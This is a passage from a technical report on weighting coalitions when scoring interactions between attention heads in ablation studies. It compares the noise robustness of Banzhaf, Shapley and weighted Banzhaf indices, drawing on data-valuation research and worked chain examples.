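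Averaging within each size can still hide an interaction whose sign depends on which other components are intact. Suppose the pair effect of heads A and B is +1 when only C is intact, −1 when only D is intact, and 0 when both or neither are. The average is then 0 at all three sizes, so every weighting by size gives the pair a score of 0, even though A and B interact strongly in half of their contexts. To detect such a pair, a researcher has to report the spread of the effects at each size as well as their mean, or sort the contexts by which components they contain.

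## Why equal weights resist noise in the value function

All the scores so far assumed exact values of $v(S)$. A real ablation run gives a measured value, which would differ slightly with other prompts or another random draw. If a weighting concentrates on a few coalitions, errors in those few runs pass into the score almost undiminished, whereas equal weights average the errors over all runs. Wang and Jia (2022) proved a theorem to this effect for single-player scores in *Data Banzhaf*, and a similar argument works for pairs.

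### Where the noise comes from

Most noise in ablation studies comes from using few prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of each connection between components of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. They also resampled their prompts 100 times and used faster approximate scores to search for the most important connections each time. On average, two of the resulting sets shared only 56 percent of their combined connections.

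Errors do more damage when researchers pick the best of many noisy results. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 14 heads in each of six models, GPT-2 small and five similar ones. They calculated how reliably every subset of these heads carries the answer in the task about Mary and John, using 2,048 prompt pairs. They then considered false claims that some small set of heads exceeds a certain success rate, which they set slightly above the best rate any such set achieves. A researcher relying on 100 prompts would have accepted these claims 38 percent of the time, because some set usually does well on a small sample by luck.

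Averaging over more prompts makes the estimate of $v$ more precise, but researchers still have to choose which kinds of prompts to include. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that GPT-2 small relies on almost entirely different connections for two groups of sentence templates in the same grammar task. Averaging over both groups gives a precise score for a mixture of two mechanisms. No weighting of coalitions can fix this, because the problem lies in the definition of $v$.

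Resample ablation adds its own noise because it takes replacement activations from randomly chosen inputs. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses 12 draws for each random replacement rule and a single evaluation for mean ablation, which is deterministic. Averaging 12 independent draws divides the standard deviation by about 3.5. Gong and colleagues draw one replacement per head and keep it in all the runs they compare. This removes the random variation from the comparison, but the result describes the network under that particular draw.

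Retraining a network can also change which heads matter. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. In networks of comparable accuracy, the same task depended on one head, two heads or at least three. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous word develop on a similar schedule across runs but end up in different places. One exception is *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which zero-ablates the 16 heads of a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions and finds a consistent ranking across five seeds.

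When someone studies one finished model with zero or mean ablation and a fixed set of prompts, repeating a run gives the same value every time. Wang and Jia, like Kwon and Zou, instead score training examples, so each coalition's value comes from a newly trained model and depends on the random seed.

### The safety margin

People who score training examples mostly want to rank them, for instance to discard the worst tenth. Wang and Jia therefore ask how much noise in the value function it takes to reverse a semivalue's ranking of two examples.

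Some players are so similar that a tiny error can reverse their order under any weighting, so the theorem covers only players that clearly differ. Players $i$ and $j$ can be compared on the coalitions $S$ of one size that contain neither of them. The average of $v(S\cup i)-v(S\cup j)$ over these coalitions is how much more $i$ adds than $j$ at that size. If this average is at least $\tau$ at every size from 0 to $n-2$, then $v$ distinguishes the two players by $\tau$.

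This condition is hard to meet. In the four-head network, head C matters more than head A, but swapping them makes a difference only when B and D are both intact. The averages at sizes 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0 and 1, so no positive $\tau$ satisfies the condition and the theorem does not apply to A and C.

We treat the errors in all $2^n$ values as one vector and measure its size by the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The safety margin is the size of the smallest error vector that can make two players tie or switch order when $v$ distinguishes them by $\tau$. This is a worst-case measure, so it requires no knowledge of where the errors come from.

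To find the margin, write $w_s$ for the weight of one context with $s$ other players. The difference between the two scores is

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}(w_s+w_{s+1})\bigl[v(S\cup i)-v(S\cup j)\bigr].$$

The coefficients $w_s+w_{s+1}$ add up to 1 over all $2^{n-2}$ coalitions $S$. The difference is therefore at least $\tau$ under every semivalue, and exactly $\tau$ in the least favourable case. An opponent who wants to cancel it with the smallest possible errors puts the largest errors where the coefficients are largest. The margin Wang and Jia obtain is

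$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_S (w_s+w_{s+1})^2}}\;\le\;\tau\,2^{n/2-1}.$$

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. The Banzhaf value has equal coefficients, so it reaches the bound, and no semivalue has a larger safety margin.

The published margins are too large by a factor of $\sqrt2$, because the proof counts only one of the two coalitions, $S\cup i$ and $S\cup j$, in each term. Leave-one-out scoring, which removes one player from the full set, shows the slip most easily. Lowering one of the two relevant runs by $\tau/2$ and raising the other by $\tau/2$ already produces a tie, and the size of these errors is $\tau/\sqrt2$, or about $0.7\tau$. The factor is the same for every semivalue, so the theorem still holds. For ten players, the margins are:

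| Score | Published margin | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | $16\tau$ | $11.3\tau$ |
| Shapley | $5.8\tau$ | $4.1\tau$ |
| Leave-one-out | $\tau$ | $0.7\tau$ |

To tie two Banzhaf values with the smallest total error, the opponent has to shift the values of 512 coalitions by $\tau/2$ each. With Shapley values, 84 percent of the squared error goes into four coalitions: $i$ alone, $j$ alone, everyone except $i$, and everyone except $j$.

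The corrected figures also apply to random errors. If each coalition's value has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the difference between two Banzhaf values is as large as the gap $\tau$ only when $\sigma=11.3\tau$. The threshold is $4.1\tau$ for Shapley values and $0.7\tau$ for leave-one-out.

Other weightings can match the Banzhaf margin, because only the sums $w_s+w_{s+1}$ have to be constant. For example, a semivalue that ignores every context of odd size has the same margin. Wang and Jia point this out but dismiss such weightings because there is no natural reason to treat odd and even sizes differently.

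Their Lipschitz result does exclude these alternatives. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which a scoring rule can magnify errors. If the list of errors in $v$ has size $e$, the list of $n$ scores moves by at most $Le$. The Banzhaf value has the smallest constant of any semivalue, $L=1/2^{n/2-1}$, and only equal weights attain it, by the equality condition in the proof.

For ten players, $L$ is 0.06 for Banzhaf. The same matrix calculation gives $\sqrt{2/n}=0.45$ for Shapley and $\sqrt{n+1}=3.3$ for leave-one-out. Shapley's constant is high because the ten scores must add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, so an error in either of these values shifts all ten scores.

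Wang and Jia give the Lipschitz result less prominence because semivalues can produce scores on different scales. In a ten-head chain worth 1, for example, each head has a Banzhaf value of 0.002 and a Shapley value of 0.1, so a small shift in the Banzhaf scores may matter more than a larger shift in the Shapley scores.

### From single scores to pairs

The closest published result for interaction indices is in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), which proves bounds on the variance from evaluating only a sample of coalitions. This report's derivation, given below, instead assumes that a researcher measures every coalition once and that each measurement contains noise.

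Let the errors be independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The pair effect in one context combines four runs, each with a plus or minus sign, so its variance is $4\sigma^2$. Different contexts never share a run, because removing $i$ and $j$ from a coalition leaves exactly one context. The variances therefore add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(I)=4\sigma^2\sum_{t=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-2}{t}w_t^2 .$$

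The weights of the $2^{n-2}$ contexts add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. The Banzhaf interaction therefore has the lowest noise of any index in the family, and no alternating weights can match it here. Its noise has standard deviation $4\sigma/2^{n/2}$. For a group of $s$ components, the same steps give $2^s\sigma/2^{n/2}$, so the noise doubles with each member added to the group.

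With ten components and all 1,024 coalitions measured once, the noise in a pair score is:

| Weighting | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Banzhaf | $0.125\sigma$ |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $p=0.7$ | $0.226\sigma$ |
| Shapley | $0.342\sigma$ |
| Chaining | $0.431\sigma$ |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $p=0.9$ | $0.904\sigma$ |
| Only the context with everything else intact | $2\sigma$ |

In the Shapley row, eight of the 1,024 runs produce 84 percent of the variance. These are the runs in which the other components are either all ablated or all intact. A researcher who repeated every run equally often would need about 7.5 times as many runs to bring Shapley's noise down to Banzhaf's.

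Statisticians know the Banzhaf figure from factorial experiments, which test every combination of several two-level factors. The textbook chapter *Chapter 4 Factorial experiments* gives the variance of a two-factor interaction as $4\sigma^2/R$ for $R$ runs. Its definition of an interaction includes a multiplier of one half, so the Banzhaf score is twice as large and has variance $16\sigma^2/R$. With 1,024 runs, the standard deviation is again $0.125\sigma$.

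In the chapter's example, chemists varied temperature, time, solvent and reagent in a reaction and ran each of the 16 combinations once. Estimating all the main effects and interactions uses all 16 measurements, leaving none to estimate $\sigma$. Researchers who use random replacement activations face the same problem and should repeat at least some of their runs.

The advantage of equal weights depends on measuring every coalition equally often. Suppose a researcher wants the effect of one pair with everything else intact, and divides 1,024 runs equally among the four coalitions involved. With 256 measurements of each, the standard deviation falls from $2\sigma$ to $0.125\sigma$, the same as the Banzhaf figure. More generally, if each coalition's share of $R$ runs is proportional to its weight, the standard deviation of the measurement noise is $4\sigma/\sqrt R$ under every weighting.

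This only works if repeated runs have fresh errors, which requires new prompts each time under mean ablation. The runs must also cover all the pairs of interest. For ten components, measuring all 45 pairs with everything else intact takes 56 coalitions. Dividing 1,024 runs equally among them gives about 18 measurements per coalition and a standard deviation of $0.47\sigma$ for each pair score. Computing Banzhaf interactions from the same number of runs, one for each of the 1,024 possible coalitions, gives all 45 pair scores a standard deviation of $0.125\sigma$.

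The case for equal weights is strongest when the same set of runs is used to score many pairs. It depends on the errors being independent across runs, which they are not when every run reuses the same small set of prompts. It also concerns only the noise in a score, and a weighting can reduce that noise while shrinking the score itself.

### Tests on training data

Wang and Jia tested whether equal weights help with realistic noise. They scored single training examples, not pairs of network components, so their experiments provide no direct evidence about interactions between heads.

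The most striking result comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. The researchers mislabelled a tenth of 2,000 images. For each scoring method, they used 50,000 training subsets, with repeats for leave-one-out, and trained five networks on each subset with different random seeds. This gave five versions of every score. They compared the rankings from these versions using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.856 for Banzhaf, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

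Part of this gap probably comes from the estimators. For the Shapley values, Wang and Jia added images one at a time in random order. One complete order of 2,000 images uses 2,000 subsets, so 50,000 subsets give each image only 25 measured contributions. For the Banzhaf values, they used maximum sample reuse, which draws on all 50,000 subsets for every image. They acknowledge that the results depend on the estimators and say they used the best one known for each score.

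The five versions of a score also came from the same subsets. A high correlation therefore shows that the training seed has little effect on the ranking, but the choice of subsets could still cause errors in it.

Wang and Jia also ran a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images and on a dataset called CPU with 200 examples, varying the noise by averaging different numbers of training runs per subset. They compared each ranking with a reference based on 50 runs per subset. Banzhaf rankings stayed closest to their reference, and on CIFAR-10 their lead grew as the noise increased. The methods again used different estimators.

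Even with the weights fixed, the choice of estimator affects robustness. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) adds Gaussian noise to the value function and compares several Banzhaf estimators. Its regression-based method was more accurate than the others, including maximum sample reuse, especially at low noise levels.

Wang and Jia also tested whether the scores are useful on 13 classification datasets. In the first task, they trained a network, sampling high-scoring examples more often, and measured its accuracy on new data. Banzhaf weights gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 datasets. Some differences were negligible. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 74.5 percent with Banzhaf and 74.0 percent with Shapley, with standard errors of almost 3 points.

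The second task was to find mislabelled examples. The researchers changed a tenth of the labels, flagged the lowest-scoring tenth of the examples and calculated the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that were mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that they flagged. Random flagging would score about 0.1. Banzhaf beat Shapley on eight datasets and tied on one, but Shapley won on these four:

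| Dataset | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Wind | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| CPU | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Wang and Jia conclude that Banzhaf performs best overall, but its mean F1 score over their 13 datasets is 0.33, compared with 0.35 for Shapley. Banzhaf did better on all four of the larger datasets, where a fixed budget gives the Shapley estimator fewer contributions per example. On the nine smaller datasets, each method did better on four, and they tied on one.

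Shapley may beat Banzhaf on some datasets because small coalitions carry more of the useful information. On Fraud, Wind and CPU, two Beta Shapley scores that favour small coalitions also beat Banzhaf, and on CPU one of them beat Shapley too. Kwon and Zou had found that mislabelled examples stand out most clearly in small training sets. If that holds for these datasets, equal weights reduce the noise but also give little total weight to the most informative coalitions.

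Deliberate changes to $v$ offer another test of stability. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) changes the measure of model performance and finds that Banzhaf rankings are more stable than those from Shapley or one Beta Shapley score on practically every dataset. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) finds that Shapley rankings are especially unstable when researchers change how they handle very small coalitions. This fits the large weight Shapley gives each of those coalitions.

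None of these comparisons varies $p$. Li and Yu vary it in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values* and find that $p=1/2$ is not always the most robust choice.

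## When unequal weights are more robust than equal ones

Equal weights minimise the noise in a pair score, but they can shrink the score by a larger factor. In a ten-head chain with every coalition measured once, a pair score has about a third as much noise under Banzhaf's weights as under Shapley's, but it is 28 times smaller. To tell from the score's sign whether the pair is synergistic, a researcher needs a high signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the true score divided by the standard deviation of its error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a ratio of 2 gives the correct sign 98 percent of the time, and a ratio of 0.5 only 69 percent.

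### The weights with the best ratio

Suppose again that the errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. If contexts with $t$ intact components have total weight $W_t$ and mean pair effect $d_t$, the ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_t W_t d_t}{2\sigma\sqrt{\sum_t W_t^2/\binom{n-2}{t}}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_t\binom{n-2}{t}d_t^2}.$$

The bound comes from writing each $W_td_t$ as $W_t/\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{t}}$ times $\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{t}}\,d_t$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when these factors are proportional, so the best total weight on size $t$ is proportional to $\binom{n-2}{t}d_t$. Since there are $\binom{n-2}{t}$ contexts of that size, each one gets a weight proportional to $d_t$. Equal weights are therefore best exactly when $d_t$ is the same at every size.

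If $d_t$ changes sign, the formula gives negative weights at some coalition sizes, which no index in the family can have. The best permitted weighting then gives zero weight to either the synergistic sizes or the redundant ones, so the index reflects only the pair's synergy or only its redundancy.

In the four-head network, the best weighting differs between pairs of heads. With $\sigma=1$, C and D have a ratio of 0.75 under Banzhaf's weights and 0.63 under Shapley's. For A and B, which interact only when everything else is intact, the ratio is 0.25 under Banzhaf's weights and 0.32 under Shapley's. The best possible ratios are 0.87 for C and D and 0.50 for A and B.

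Chains make the pattern clearer. Take ten components, of which $r$ must all be intact for the network to score 1. With $\sigma=1$, two members of the chain have these ratios:

| Components required, $r$ | Banzhaf | Shapley | Weighted Banzhaf, $p=0.7$ | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.00 | 2.92 | 4.42 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 1.46 | 3.09 | 4.24 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.97 | 2.16 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
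| 6 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Banzhaf has a higher ratio than Shapley up to $r=5$, and Shapley has the higher ratio from $r=6$. The crossover is the same for any $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ divides every entry. However, $p=0.7$ beats both from $r=4$ to $r=8$, and at $r=6$ it almost reaches the best possible ratio. Shapley beats Banzhaf on long chains because it gives more weight to nearly complete contexts, but it gives just as much to nearly empty ones, where the chain's pairs have no effect and only add noise. Raising $p$ shifts weight toward the nearly complete contexts and away from the nearly empty ones.

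These figures assume that the researcher runs every coalition equally often. If the researcher instead uses all the runs on one pair and divides them in proportion to the weights, robustness depends only on the size of the score. Shapley is then as robust as Banzhaf at $r=3$ and more robust from $r=4$ onward. Measuring only with everything else intact is more robust than both from $r=3$ onward.

Using the same runs to measure $d_t$ and to set the weights from it exaggerates the result. A score weighted this way is never smaller in magnitude than the Banzhaf estimate from those runs, even if the pair does not interact. A researcher should choose the weights from separate runs and use the same weights for all pairs being compared.

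### What the safety margin assumes

The calculation also shows when Wang and Jia's theorem on safety margins is relevant. The theorem covers only players whose contributions differ by at least $\tau$ at every coalition size. In the worst case, every weighting then has the same signal, so the one with the least noise is the most robust.

The matching condition for a pair would be an effect of at least $\tau$ at every context size. No pair in a chain of three or more components meets this condition, because the empty context lacks the rest of the chain. The theorem therefore does not justify preferring equal weights for pairs that interact only in some contexts, where the choice of weights matters most.

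Research on selecting training data also suggests that the best weights depend on which coalition sizes carry the signal. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, scores that favour small coalitions worked well for selecting a small share of the examples, but fell behind as the share grew. Shapley performed best overall. It gives each coalition size the same total weight, so it is a reasonable hedge for someone who does not know in advance which sizes will matter.

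### Noise that depends on coalition size

Errors may be larger in some runs than in others. If a pair effect measured in one context of size $t$ has variance $u_t$, and the errors are still independent, the best weight for that context is proportional to $d_t/u_t$, so noisier sizes should count for less.

For training data, it is unclear which coalition sizes are noisiest. Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, write that performance typically varies more when the training set is small, but *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* suggests that contributions to large coalitions may vary more.

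In ablation, which weights are more robust depends partly on the score. An accuracy of $a$ measured on $N$ independent prompts has variance $a(1-a)/N$. On a yes-or-no task, the accuracy of a heavily ablated model that guesses has about five times the variance of a complete model's 95 percent accuracy. On a task where the ablated model is always wrong, its accuracy has no variance. Considering noise alone, the first case favours a higher $p$ and the second a lower one.

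### Kronecker noise and the most robust $p$

Li and Yu use a simple model of such noise to work out which $p$ is most robust. Each component $i$ has two random factors with mean zero, $\varepsilon_{i1}$ for when it is intact and $\varepsilon_{i0}$ for when it is ablated. The error in $v(S)$ is the product of one factor per component:

$$\prod_{i\in S}\varepsilon_{i1}\prod_{i\notin S}\varepsilon_{i0}.$$

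Factors of different components are independent. Within each component, the intact factor has variance $k_{11}$, the ablated factor has variance $k_{00}$, and their covariance is $k_{01}$. The covariance between the errors of two runs is then a product with one term per component: $k_{11}$ if the component is intact in both runs, $k_{00}$ if it is ablated in both, and $k_{01}$ if it is intact in one and ablated in the other. Li and Yu call this Kronecker noise, because the covariance matrix for all $2^n$ runs is the Kronecker product of $n$ copies of the two-by-two covariance matrix. With ten components, these three numbers determine all 524,800 distinct entries of the full matrix.

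The best $p$ follows from the error in one component's weighted Banzhaf value. Averaging over the contexts turns the products into

$$(\varepsilon_{i1}-\varepsilon_{i0})\prod_{j\ne i}\bigl[p\,\varepsilon_{j1}+(1-p)\,\varepsilon_{j0}\bigr].$$

The first factor does not involve $p$. Each of the others is a mixture of two noisy quantities, with variance $p^2k_{11}+(1-p)^2k_{00}+2p(1-p)k_{01}$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the minimum:

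$$p^*=\frac{k_{00}-k_{01}}{k_{00}+k_{11}-2k_{01}}.$$

Li and Yu assume that $k_{01}$ is smaller than both variances, which keeps $p^*$ strictly between 0 and 1. If the two variances are equal, $p^*=1/2$ and the Banzhaf value is the most robust. If the errors are larger when components are ablated, $p^*$ is above 1/2, so the index gives more weight to larger coalitions.

Li and Yu's criterion is stricter than low variance in each score. They measure the uncertainty of the whole list of $n$ scores by the highest entropy that any noise with the given covariances could produce. Normally distributed noise gives this maximum, which rises with the determinant of the scores' covariance matrix. A semivalue could have a small determinant even if its individual scores are noisy, provided that their errors are strongly correlated. Li and Yu prove that the weighted Banzhaf value at $p^*$ has the smallest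 determinant of any semivalue, and that it is the only one to reach this minimum when there are more than three players.

How far $p^*$ lies from 1/2 depends heavily on how correlated the errors in different runs are. Suppose the complete version of a 144-head network has a tenth of the noise variance of the empty version. Then $p^*$ is only 0.504 if errors in different runs are uncorrelated, but about 0.70 if two runs that differ in one head have errors correlated at 0.98. Ablation runs that share prompts may well have correlations this high. But $p^*$ is then difficult to estimate, because the formula subtracts nearly equal numbers.

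### Tests with artificial and real noise

Li and Yu first added artificial Kronecker noise to the exact values of a small game with ten training examples. They used variances of 1.5 and 0.5, then swapped them, and tried several covariances. With no covariance, the formula gives $p^*=0.75$ in one case and 0.25 in the other. They report that the predicted $p^*$ preserved the true ranking well and that $p=1/2$ was not always best. This confirms the mathematics, but they designed the noise to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

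Next, they measured the real noise from training models on subsets of ten examples and fitted the three covariance numbers to it. The fitted $p^*$ was 0.5255 for the iris dataset and 0.5341 for the phoneme dataset. These values gave the most consistent rankings and the lowest variance of the scores tested, which included weighted Banzhaf values at steps of 0.05 and four Beta Shapley scores. But both are so close to 1/2 that the results give little reason to abandon equal weights.

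Stronger evidence comes from a larger experiment, in which Li and Yu compared rankings from ten random seeds on 20 datasets with 1,000 or 2,000 training examples. The $p$ that gave the most consistent rankings was below 1/2 on 16 datasets, above it on three and equal to it on one. The gain over Banzhaf varied widely, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.832 to 0.840 on covertype and from 0.729 to 0.959 on gas. Some of this advantage comes from picking the best of 21 values of $p$ after seeing the results. On two datasets the best value was $p=0$, where Li and Yu could calculate the scores exactly, without the sampling error that affects values of $p$ between 0 and 1.

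The best $p$ also changed with the size of the problem. For the phoneme dataset, it was 0.85 in the larger experiment, compared with the 0.5341 fitted with ten examples. A $p$ fitted to the noise on ten attention heads may therefore not suit the whole model.

Li and Yu's results also show that the most consistent rankings are not necessarily the most useful. They mislabelled a fifth of the examples in each of 20 datasets and used the scores to find them. The most consistent $p$ did not detect the most errors on any dataset. On 2dplanes, rankings were most consistent at $p=0.80$, but detection was best at $p=0.05$, with an F1 score of 0.609, compared with 0.346 for Banzhaf. On 13 datasets, $p=0.05$ detected errors best. Kwon and Zou's finding that mislabelled examples stand out in small training sets would explain why such a low $p$ works well.

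### What carries over to pairs

The same formula for $p^*$ applies to pairs. The error in a pair score has two difference factors, one for each member, and $n-2$ of the same mixtures, so the same $p$ minimises its variance. In an appendix, Li and Yu extend the full entropy result to interaction scores for any collection of groups, which can include all the pairs in a network.

The extension still accounts only for noise. With independent errors of equal size, $p^*$ is 1/2 for every pair, regardless of its interactions. For the ten-component chains above, however, the $p$ with the best signal-to-noise ratio is 0.61 when four components are required, 0.71 when six are, and 0.82 when eight are. A researcher looking for long chains should therefore choose a $p$ above $p^*$. The experiments do not apply to pairs either, since they all rank single training examples.

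### Errors that line up

Equal weights work well against independent errors, but errors in different runs may reinforce each other. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) compares scoring methods under two different limits on the errors. It writes each method as a matrix that turns the $2^n$ values of $v$ into $n$ scores, one for each input feature.

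One possible assumption is that no value of $v$ is wrong by more than $e$. The score of a single component can then change by at most $2e$ under any weighting, because it is a weighted average of differences between two runs. The corresponding operator norm, which bounds the change in the whole list of scores, is $2\sqrt n$ for Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out. By the same argument, a pair score can change by up to $4e$ under any weighting, since each pair effect combines four runs.

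The other limit is on the sum of the squared errors. The relevant quantity is the spectral norm, the Lipschitz constant that Wang and Jia found to be smallest for Banzhaf. Lin and colleagues confirm this and also show that the Shapley value has the smallest spectral norm among methods whose scores must add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The Shapley result is not an argument for Shapley interactions, whose scores do not add up to this total.

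The relevant limit depends on where the errors come from. If each run uses fresh prompts, the errors are largely independent and the spectral norm is the better guide. If all runs use the same unrepresentative prompts, the errors may exaggerate a pair's effect in every context, and no weighting is guaranteed to protect against this. More varied prompts would then help more than different weights. An error that shifts all runs equally cancels in the pair effect.

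Lin and colleagues use the operator norm to bound how much scores can change after a small change to the input or the model. They acknowledge that these bounds are often much larger than the actual changes, so equal bounds do not mean that the three methods are equally stable in practice. In their experiments, they made Shapley scores more stable by training the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, rather than by changing the coalition weights.

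### Changing the measure of performance

Replacing accuracy with another measure changes $v$ for all coalitions at once, and the changes are not random. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* tests this on training examples by comparing rankings based on accuracy with rankings based on other measures. One is the F1 score, and another is log loss, which also takes the model's confidence into account. Kendall's correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. These are the results for five of the eight datasets:

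| Dataset | Accuracy and F1: Shapley | Accuracy and F1: Banzhaf | Accuracy and log loss: Shapley | Accuracy and log loss: Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

When the metric changes from accuracy to F1, Banzhaf rankings change less than Shapley rankings on seven of the eight datasets, all but Pol. All the scores for a dataset come from the same random orderings of the examples, so the difference cannot be due to different sampling methods, as it might be in Wang and Jia's experiments.

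The paper explains this geometrically. Each example has two scores, one for each of two basic performance measures, and is plotted as a point in the plane. Any weighted sum of the two measures corresponds to a direction, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction. As the direction turns, two examples swap places when it becomes perpendicular to the line between them. If all points lie on one line through the origin, all pairs swap at the same angle, so the ranking stays the same across a wide range of measures. Banzhaf scores lie close to such a line on all the datasets tested.

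The paper compares weightings by how far the direction can turn, on average, before 500 of the 4,950 pairs of examples swap order, as a fraction of the maximum possible. On Credit, this fraction is 0.82 for Banzhaf and 0.08 for Shapley.

Banzhaf's advantage comes from concentrating on middle-sized coalitions. On the Titanic dataset, the two basic measures agree most about examples' contributions at these sizes. On the Breast dataset, they agree well at all sizes, and Shapley is slightly more stable than Banzhaf once the test allows 1,000 swaps. If two measures of a network's performance agreed best when most heads were intact, a higher $p$ would probably give more stable scores.

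The log-loss results are more worrying for ablation studies. With log loss, Shapley rankings agree better than Banzhaf rankings on five of the eight datasets, including three of those in the table. Log loss does not fit the paper's geometric model of classification measures. But replacing accuracy with log loss is much like replacing it with logit difference in an ablation study, because both replacements also reflect how far the correct answer scores above the others.

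*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* likewise finds limits to Banzhaf's stability. Banzhaf rankings are more stable than Shapley rankings when researchers change how they treat very small coalitions, but about equally unstable when they replace mean squared error with its square root or change the relative cost of false positives. Leave-one-out rankings stay the same under any order-preserving transformation of the score, because every example is compared with the same full set.

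Pair effects lack this protection, even with everything else intact. Suppose a network's mean squared error is 1 with two heads intact, 4 with either one ablated, and 8 with both ablated. If $v$ is the negative of this error, the pair effect is $-1+4+4-8=-1$, which is redundancy. If $v$ is the negative of the error's square root, the pair effect is $-1+2+2-2.83=0.17$, which is synergy. If the four error values are the same in every context, the pair effect changes sign under every weighting. Researchers should therefore choose a performance measure before they compare weightings, and check whether the signs hold under a second measure.

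### Stability in a replication

Semmler and de Benito Delgado replicated an evaluation of Classwise-Shapley, which scores a training example separately for its effect on its own class and on other classes. They added Wang and Jia's Data Banzhaf, ran each method 20 times on nine datasets, and checked how many of the highest-ranked examples stayed at the top in all 20 runs. Data Banzhaf was generally the most stable, although Classwise-Shapley did better on Covertype, which has seven classes of very unequal size. No examples stayed consistently at the top under Shapley or Beta Shapley.

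The rankings were nevertheless unstable overall because each run sampled different subsets. The data split was fixed and the model's training was deterministic, so the same subset always received the same value and noise in $v$ played no part. Data Banzhaf needed only about a hundredth as many evaluations as the other semivalues, which supports its sampling method more than equal weights.

Leave-one-out rankings hardly changed because they involve no sampling, but Semmler and de Benito Delgado point out that stability alone does not make a score useful. Data Banzhaf was better than Classwise-Shapley at finding influential examples on eight of the nine datasets, yet it was poor at finding mislabelled ones. They tentatively suggest that this is because mislabelled examples are rare in small subsets and have little effect in large ones.

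A researcher scoring pairs of heads can separate the two sources of instability by repeating the estimate once with new coalitions and the same prompts, and once with new prompts and the same coalitions. If only the new coalitions change the ranking, the remedy is more coalitions or a better estimator. If the new prompts change it, the noise is in $v$, and changing $p$ may help.

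## Estimating the scores from a limited number of ablation runs

A network with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and $2^{144}$ coalitions. A researcher can perform perhaps ten thousand runs, so every score is an estimate from a tiny sample. Its accuracy depends on which coalitions the researcher runs and how they combine the results.

### Plain Monte Carlo

The direct method estimates the Banzhaf interaction from its definition. The researcher flips a fair coin for each component outside the pair to get a random context, runs the four coalitions in the pair effect, and repeats this for many contexts. The mean of the pair effects is an unbiased estimate of the score. If pair effects have a standard deviation of $\sigma_\Delta$ across contexts, $m$ runs cover $m/4$ contexts and give a standard error of $2\sigma_\Delta/\sqrt m$.

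Suppose $v$ is accuracy, $\sigma_\Delta$ is 0.05, and the researcher wants a standard error of 0.004. One pair then takes about 625 runs, which is manageable, but all 10,296 pairs take 6.4 million. Pairs can share some runs if the researcher starts from one random coalition and switches each component and each pair of components in turn. This takes 10,441 runs and gives one sample of every pair's effect. Repeating it with new random coalitions until the standard error reaches 0.004 takes about 1.6 million runs, still far too many for most studies.

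### Maximum sample reuse

Wang and Jia solve this problem for single components with maximum sample reuse (MSR), which uses every run for every score. For pairs, the researcher draws $m$ coalitions by flipping a fair coin for every component, including $i$ and $j$. They then sort the runs into four groups by which of $i$ and $j$ are intact, and combine the group means:

$$\hat I_B(\{i,j\})=\bar v_{\text{both}}-\bar v_{i\text{ only}}-\bar v_{j\text{ only}}+\bar v_{\text{neither}}.$$

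Within each group, independent coin flips still determine whether each of the other components is ablated. Each group's mean therefore estimates one term of the pair effect, averaged over all contexts with equal weight. The researcher can score another pair by sorting the same runs again.

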